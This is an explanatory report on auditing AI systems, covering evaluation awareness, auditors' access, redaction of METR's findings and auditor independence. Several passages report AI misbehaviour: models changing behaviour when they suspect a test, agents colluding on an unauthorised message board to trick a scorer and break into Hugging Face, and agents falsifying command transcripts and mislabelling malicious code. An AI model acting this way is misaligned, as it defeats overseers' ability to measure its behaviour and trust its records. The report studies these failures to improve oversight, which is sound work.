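Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect a test, but a language model may come to detect one without anyone intending it to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

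A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during Anthropic's own audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that the company barely estimated how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

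Other experiments suggest that the effect varies between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls tentative, tested models on a task where they tended to cheat. Adding one line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

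In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. An auditor therefore can't assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is in use, or correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

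Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could appear harmless until release, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. Normally, 299 tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of the runs, only about 12 runs remain in which it did not. If only those 12 are informative, their clean results can rule out only failure rates above about 22%. This is a pessimistic reading, since many models probably behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, but the auditor needs evidence that this model does before claiming a failure rate below 1%.

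An auditor can run each task twice, with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did. A large difference shows that the model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested, and the auditor should report both rates. A small difference may mean that testing doesn't affect the model's behaviour, or that the model detected the test even without the announcement. To find out which, the auditor can take measurements in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. Hsu and Arnesen could make that comparison because they had records of how OpenAI's models behaved with real users.

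## What auditors cannot see without the company's cooperation

An outside auditor who wanted to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, would have to ask the company for its records. The company can refuse unless a law or contract gives the auditor a right to see them.

### Kinds of access

An auditor with access to a hiring tool may have a login to try it out, a copy of the model, or permission to work on site at the vendor's office. Each kind of access lets the auditor check only some claims.

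| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Whatever the vendor publishes | The vendor has published a bias audit in the past year | The figures in that audit are right |
| Query access | The tool's answers to applications the auditor chooses | Two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get the same score | The vendor did not train the tool on past decisions that favoured men |
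| Model internals | The weights, and the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | A score came from the application the auditor submitted, not another one | The vendor tested for bias before launch |
| Training data and logs | What the model learned from, and records of its use | The training data covered all five regions | No manager knew of a gap in the data |
| Internal documents and staff | Emails, minutes, test reports and interviews | A manager saw the test results before approving the launch | The tool behaves as the test reports describe |

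Auditors have to run a vendor's tool to learn how it behaves, even if they have read every email at the company, and they can't learn what the managers knew from test runs alone, even 10,000 of them.

Companies have reasons to limit even query access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite research in which outsiders used queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a copy.

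### When data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with little access to a model can compensate with more data or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out an audit task on another model. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it could make, and its size, which represented computing power. They trained and tested probes 64 times for each combination of these settings, then looked for combinations that performed equally well.

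A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does part of the calculation. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the score or word probabilities behind the answer, then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

**fairness gap = | average prediction for women − average prediction for men |**

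For this task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and deliberately gave them gaps of different sizes. The probe was given between 4 and 100 queries to a model, with the answers, and estimated the model's gap. Except with small probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3.

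Access helped little because the fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. Suppose the hiring tool recommends 20% of both men and women. If the auditor submits 50 applications from each, the typical chance error in the measured gap is:

**√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.08**

That is eight percentage points. It falls to 0.8 points with 5,000 applications from each sex, even if the auditor never sees the model's weights.

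Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In another task, the developer reported either a model's real answer to a query or its answer to a similar input that had the opposite result. This would be like the hiring vendor receiving a woman's application and returning the result for a similar man. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probe rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect probe scores 1.

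Probes that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Seeing the model's score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input a further 0.05. Probes with the most access therefore averaged only about 0.69, although that figure includes probes with very little data. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data barely helped.

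This result limits what an auditor can conclude from the fairness task, in which every model returned its real answers. If the vendor can swap answers, an auditor who sends 10,000 queries will get a precise estimate of the gap in the swapped answers instead of the gap in the tool's own. The auditor then has to look inside the model or send queries that the vendor can't distinguish from a customer's.

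The remaining task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion weights. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe given one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. A probe given both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. For Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

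The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, such as a model claiming not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probe failed completely for two of the models. More data usually made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned to recognise instructed lies rather than lying in general. An auditor with access to a model's internals therefore still needs examples of the behaviour they are looking for.

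For a fairness audit, an auditor could reasonably accept more queries instead of the model's weights, provided the answers are genuine. Goyal and colleagues' exact figures for this trade-off are less useful, because the models in their fairness and manipulation tasks took only five inputs, and their charts of equally good combinations use the best of 64 runs on the test data. An auditor in the field wouldn't know which run was best. They also didn't study logs, internal documents or interviews, which auditors and companies often argue about most.

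### How a company can limit an audit it has agreed to

Suppose the hiring vendor agrees to an audit but asks the auditor to look only at sex, not age. It might also allow only two days, or choose which logs to hand over. Such limits on scope, timing and material reduce what the auditor learns, so the conclusion may be wrong or too narrow.

The vendor could instead show the auditor everything but impose a confidentiality agreement, redact the report, or keep the right to block publication. These restrictions would not make the auditor's conclusion less sound, but they would make it harder for the supermarket chain to judge.

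METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. In 2026, OpenAI mainly restricted what METR could investigate, and Anthropic mainly restricted what METR could publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behavior. They took no payment, according to METR's opening statement, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned two days but invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data.

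*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning. The investigators could use these to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in detail. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

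The investigators also had to consider whether the transcripts were accurate, because the agents had tried to falsify them. In more than 7% of transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Greenblatt describes the cases they found as easily noticed trials. Agents also tried to edit existing transcripts, but the investigators saw no sign that any agent had changed the originals.

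OpenAI limited the investigation to the attack on Hugging Face and largely to the week of 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of the company's own inquiry. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could answer only seven questions agreed in advance. The report explains how the agents cooperated, but not whether OpenAI could have stopped them sooner.

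The investigators also couldn't query the internal model behind most of the attack. They could read the reasons its agents gave, but they couldn't rerun a task with different instructions to see whether the agents would still cheat. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a plausible security measure, but it doesn't explain the seven-day window, since the investigators could have read transcripts from May or late July without the model.

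Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had set these limits and why it had not preserved about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity. If the missing logs held a tenth of all transcripts, the true share of transcripts with falsified commands could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the missing ones contained any, to about 17%, if all of them did. The main findings about the message board would hold either way, because so many agents used it.

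With so little time, the investigators relied on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read much of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out roughly 5% of the activity. In one case, an AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately described a malicious code change as harmless. The investigators noticed, and saw no evidence that the reviewer had understated the deception on purpose. With more time, they could have read more transcripts themselves and found out how often AI reviewers failed in this way.

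OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that the report noted every redaction important to its conclusions. The published findings are therefore fairly easy to assess, but they cover only a small part of what happened.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more access at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. No outside source was available for this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and were unpaid, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes data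 on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

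Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

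Readers can still examine some of the case. METR used Anthropic's version of a public index that combines benchmark scores, and estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. Across that wider range, Anthropic would have made between 13 months' and nearly three years' worth of its earlier progress in a year. To narrow the range, or to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI, readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, according to Mowshowitz.

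METR explains that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. A second team might reasonably interpret the same evidence differently. Redaction is therefore most harmful when evidence is ambiguous, because a second opinion is most useful then. Hiding a single clear number would be less of a problem, since METR would only have to copy it correctly.

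Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. The company knows what is in the redacted passages, so its agreement is some evidence that METR did not misread the data. The evidence is weak, though, because a finding of rapid progress may also make a company that sells AI look good.

METR's access let it correct a misleading impression. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

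The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

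### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

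Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the reply, also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argues that Anthropic can still show it to a committee in confidence.

Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says it fears that rivals will learn from the material, but rivals would not see a confidential copy unless it leaked. A leak is a real risk, though, and a committee of MPs may lack the expertise to reinterpret data on model training. Anthropic could reduce both problems by showing the evidence to a second technical team on the same terms as METR and letting that team publish whether it reached the same conclusions.

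### The case for keeping evidence secret

Auditors often need to see information that nobody should publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious users, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. An auditor who finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, for example, shouldn't publish the instructions, even if readers would need them to repeat the test.

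Safety could also justify the redactions in METR's assessment. If AI research is moving too fast, publishing methods that speed it up could make matters worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

Companies may also open more of their records if they can control what becomes public. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in Anthropic's case but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. This is a fair defence of a voluntary arrangement, but it is weaker where the law requires an audit, because the company no longer has to be persuaded to take part.

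In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR researchers who went to OpenAI, argues for publishing the evidence itself. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If evaluators publish only verdicts, other researchers can't develop the standards that future evaluators would need. Readers can accept a confidential check of a bank balance because everyone agrees on how to do one, but a confidential verdict on the acceleration of AI research requires much more trust because there is no agreed way to measure it.

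### Making refusals visible

A company has more to lose by refusing access if its auditor has to tell readers about the refusal. The auditor could publish a list of what it requested, when, and what it received. The hiring vendor's report might then show that the auditor asked for logs from five regions and got four. The chain considering the vendor's tool would know to ask about the fifth region, or to buy a different tool.

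FTI did something similar when it noted that X had withheld privileged material from its audit. But an auditor can list only what it thought to request. If the company keeps a second set of test results that outsiders don't know about, the list will look complete. The list also needs dates, because a company can answer every request in full but too late for the auditor to use the material.

An auditor can also publish its view of each redaction. Readers need to know what kind of evidence is missing, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether the auditor thinks the company had good reason to remove it. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covers the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, indicates where its conclusions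 draw on non-public evidence. But it does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, although the report relied on it substantially.

For the November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. An auditor in that position can at least state how far its conclusion would change without the hidden evidence. For example, METR could give both the range it reached from all the evidence and the range it would have reached from the published data alone. Companies could also put an end date on each redaction, since a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years.

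These disclosures help readers only if the auditor is frank, and an auditor who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be polite.

### Compelling a company to answer

When audits are voluntary, the company can decide which incidents anyone investigates. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. California already requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the state's narrow definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

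Legislators can question companies directly, but they may not get full answers. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security incidents. Both replied, but neither was as transparent as the members had asked, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Congress could also subpoena the documents, as Mowshowitz recommends for METR's full report.

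Private auditors can only request information and access from an AI company, but the EU's AI Office can demand them. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses, or that supplies incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

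These powers would make it much harder for a company to limit an inquiry to one week of logs. But officials still have to know what to ask for. They must also protect trade secrets, so a buyer or researcher may learn little more than before. The Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market, so an unreleased research model, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, may not be covered.

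### Auditing without permission

Some audits need no cooperation from the company. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs through commercial face-analysis services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The services misjudged the sex of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru could show this without seeing the models or the training data because their claim concerned only outputs, as did the fairness task that Goyal and colleagues studied.

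The auditors could not have shown why the error rates differed. Poor training data was a likely cause, but they would have needed the data to check. A company can also block an outsider's account or forbid outside testing in its terms of service. A supermarket chain that wants to test a hiring tool regularly should therefore have its contract guarantee the right to do so.

Victims and customers hold evidence that the company doesn't control. Hugging Face could compare its server records with the attacks described in OpenAI's transcripts, and an attack that appeared only in the server records would suggest a missing transcript. Hugging Face's records would not contain the agents' reasoning or anything they did inside OpenAI.

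Outsiders have the most trouble assessing models that a company uses but has not released. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the company's rate of progress had not changed. That argument became untenable once METR added the scores of internal models, which it had only because Anthropic provided them.

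## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no fee from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it needed an invitation from each. Most commercial auditors need both an invitation and payment from the company they audit. If the vendor chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, the supermarket chain has to consider whether the auditor felt free to report bad news.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

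Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence and the criteria influence the conclusion, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the auditor's interests and relationships would see no cause for doubt. An auditor who owns shares in the vendor does not appear independent but might still report a fault that halves their value. An auditor with no shares might appear independent and still pass the vendor's tool for fear of losing the client.

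Outsiders can't observe an auditor's motives, so independence rules mostly deal with appearance. They typically ban auditors from owning shares in the auditee or selling it certain other services, ties that someone can check in contracts and registers. They usually don't restrict the audit fee. Ghanem and Al-Bander also object that professional codes give a yes-or-no answer. That answer may show that an auditor qualifies as independent, but not whether the vendor supplies 1% or 10% of the auditor's income.

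### Does payment by the auditee bias reports?

The argument that auditors are biased when the company being audited chooses and pays them has three premises: the company wants a clean report, the auditor wants repeat work, and readers of the report rarely discover errors. If all three hold, an auditor who passes faulty systems will win more business than one who fails them.

Some companies that pay for audits want accurate findings. A vendor's managers, for example, may prefer to learn that their tool is biased from an auditor rather than from a court. But they can commission a private review for that and still want the report customers see to show no problems.

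The wish for repeat work is easier to quantify. Suppose the auditor earns $30,000 a year in profit from the vendor and expects to keep the work for five more years. A failing report puts that $150,000 at risk. If being caught passing a faulty tool would cost the auditor $3 million in damages and lost clients, an auditor who cared only about money would pass it whenever the chance of being caught was below 5%.

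Credit ratings offer some evidence that such sums matter. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

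Nearly all platforms audited under the DSA got negative opinions from auditors they paid themselves, but this is weak evidence that payment doesn't influence auditors. One failure is enough for a negative opinion, so a platform had little hope of avoiding one, whichever auditor it hired. Platforms can still look for an auditor who is more lenient on particular points. X replaced FTI after a critical report, and its next auditor gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. X may have had other reasons for switching, but other auditors will have noticed that FTI lost the client after criticizing it.

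Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that reputation and liability keep auditors honest, since an auditor with a hundred clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one. This argument is good where readers choose the auditor, or where auditees lose customers by hiring a lax one. But if auditees choose and readers can't tell good audits from bad, a reputation for leniency can be worth more than one for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues think large firms in concentrated markets have better incentives, but add that recent American history shows these incentives aren't enough without regulatory oversight. EY, for example, had a worldwide reputation to protect, yet it reportedly failed to ask Wirecard's bank about the missing cash.

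Liability also depends on someone discovering the error and proving that the auditor was at fault. It can make auditors vaguer instead of more accurate, because an auditor who fears a lawsuit can decline to give an opinion. Both replies therefore work only if, contrary to the third premise, errors regularly come to light. In AI they often won't, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and the chain may never count its recommendations by region.

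### An experiment on pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when the auditee neither chooses nor pays the auditor. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories have had to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution. The auditor visits three times a year and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

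The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator had such a low opinion of the reports that it barely reviewed them, which further reduced the risk of filing a false one.

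The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to audits by private firms. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. For the plants in the treatment group, the rules for 2009 and 2010 were as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
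- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. Duflo and colleagues call these repeats "backchecks". Half of them took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

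Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants still under the old rules. This allowed Duflo and colleagues to compare reported with measured pollution in both groups.

| | Old rules: audits | Old rules: backchecks | New rules: audits | New rules: backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | about 85% | 56% | about 67% | about 62% |
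| Particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

The gap was wider for particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, than for all pollutants together. Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the backchecks found 59%. The auditors therefore reported at most about one in eight violations.

Auditors were probably writing down figures that would pass without attracting attention. Some plants may also have cleaned up for the audit, since they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were. That can't explain most of the gap, because real readings vary a lot from plant to plant and a brief clean-up would not have brought nearly three-quarters of them to just under the limit.

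False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules, though the particulate readings in the table show that some remained. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing only reports by the same firm, Duflo and colleagues found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, slightly more than the 15 points they found overall. When they also adjusted for the pollution measured in the backchecks, the difference within firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance. On the whole, the evidence suggests that the old system didn't simply attract dishonest firms, because the same firms reported more honestly when the plant was no longer their customer.

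About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others, a modest amount relative to the differences between plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

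The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

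### Which part of the treatment worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and backchecks, because the treated plants got all four together, so a government that copies only the random assignment can't expect the same 80% reduction.

When the bonus for accuracy began a year later, reported pollution in the treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for backchecks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately if a college had recently checked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

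Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. An auditor who expected backchecks but wasn't randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency to get rehired. And a randomly assigned auditor paid 24,000 rupees couldn't afford to take all the measurements. This reasoning seems right, and it counts against reforms that change only one of these parts.

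### No agreed meter for AI

Auditors and backcheckers in Gujarat measured particulates at the same chimney with the same equipment and procedures, and the law set a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Some AI audits are almost as standardized. If two auditors run the same 10,000 applications through the hiring tool, they should get similar results for how often it recommends men and how often it recommends women, so a regulator could base the auditors' pay on accuracy.

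Other audits have no such number. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate, and no measurement or benchmark will settle the question. If their pay depended on matching a second auditor's findings, they would earn more by guessing what that auditor would probably say, and anyone who found a danger the second auditor missed would lose money. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits measurable claims, but could do harm if a regulator used it for judgements.

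The small number of AI companies also makes random assignment harder. The regulator in Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms to match at random. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an assigned auditor might have worked for the auditee or a rival the year before. The auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning the client's business is expensive, as in financial auditing.

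The results on conduct may apply least to AI audits. The plants that reduced their pollution had a regulator willing to cut off their electricity. New York's hiring law requires no action after a bad audit, so more honest auditing for bias might not change the tool.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Governments and companies can separate auditors from auditees in several ways, and each removes a different pressure.

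| Arrangement | What it prevents | What could still bias the report |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The auditee choosing a lenient firm | Side payments, or favouritism by the regulator |
| All auditees pay into a pool | One auditee withholding the fee | Auditees running the pool together and preferring lenient firms |
| A fixed fee | Auditors undercutting each other by skipping tests | A fee too low to pay for the work |
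| Rotation after a set number of years | Decades of income from one client | The next client also chooses its auditor |
| A cooling-off period | Staff moving straight between the auditor and the auditee | The audit fee itself |
| An insurer chooses and pays | The payer gaining from a missed fault that the policy covers | Indifference to harm that the policy doesn't cover |
| The government chooses and pays | The auditee using money as leverage | Budget cuts, or pressure to protect a favoured company |

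Rotation is popular with reformers, and Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of it for financial auditors in the early 2000s, though Congress didn't adopt it. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. An auditor who had to leave one plant still wanted the next plant's business, so rotation does little as long as auditees choose their auditors. Rotation also has a drawback in AI, because the auditor has to leave just as it begins to understand the developer's systems. The DSA allows an auditor to stay for ten years, which preserves more of that knowledge but also more of the auditor's dependence on the company it audits.

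Cooling-off periods cover jobs and consulting contracts. They are worth having because auditors and developers recruit from the same few hundred specialists, but a period of several years could leave no qualified person eligible to do the audit.

Insurers have an unusually good reason to want accurate audit reports, since they lose money when a system they cover fails. But their financial interest ends at the policy's limit. If an insurer covers $10 million and a failure does $1 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Insurers are therefore better placed to pay for audits of hiring tools than for audits of catastrophic risks.

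For frontier developers, pooling the funding and having a regulator assign the auditors looks most promising, because it is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Money shouldn't be the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a level 2 audit at $1 million or more, so auditing six developers at that level might cost the pool $6 million or more a year. It is harder to find a regulator with the legal power to assign auditors and the expertise to choose them.

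Anthropic proposed a lighter arrangement in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's framework would legally require developers of advanced AI to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator must have no "financial interest in the developer", and its reviewers must be free of major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the redactions were appropriate. Evaluators would have to keep confidential information secret but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

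That freedom would make it harder for a developer to suppress a bad review. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, and could hire a more lenient one next time. A ban on financial interests normally covers shares and loans. If it also covered fees, someone other than the developer would have to pay the evaluator. A law based on this framework would be stronger if it stated whether the ban covers fees, and if it required a developer that changed evaluators to publish the reason alongside the former evaluator's account.

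### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the yes-or-no question about independence with three grades, each from 0 to 3. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, where the auditor may also use AI.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model and tools | The agent itself |
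| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The company that holds the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | Someone who falsified a record before an outside witness received its fingerprint |
| 3 | An outside party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI components, with a separate route to the data | Only someone who broke the secure hardware |

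The middle column is there because similar models tend to miss the same faults. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, on the reasoning that someone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest point. Even with an auditor appointed by a regulator, an audit would get a 0 overall if the auditor used the auditee's own model to read logs that the model wrote about itself.

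The investigation of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gets a 1 overall at best. The investigators came from outside organisations and took no payment, but OpenAI invited them and they had no enforceable right of access, so they can't get more than a 2 for control. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. The material that only AI read gets about a 1, and arguably a 0 where Sol was reading about its own activity. The source of the transcripts gets a 1 because they came from OpenAI's logs.

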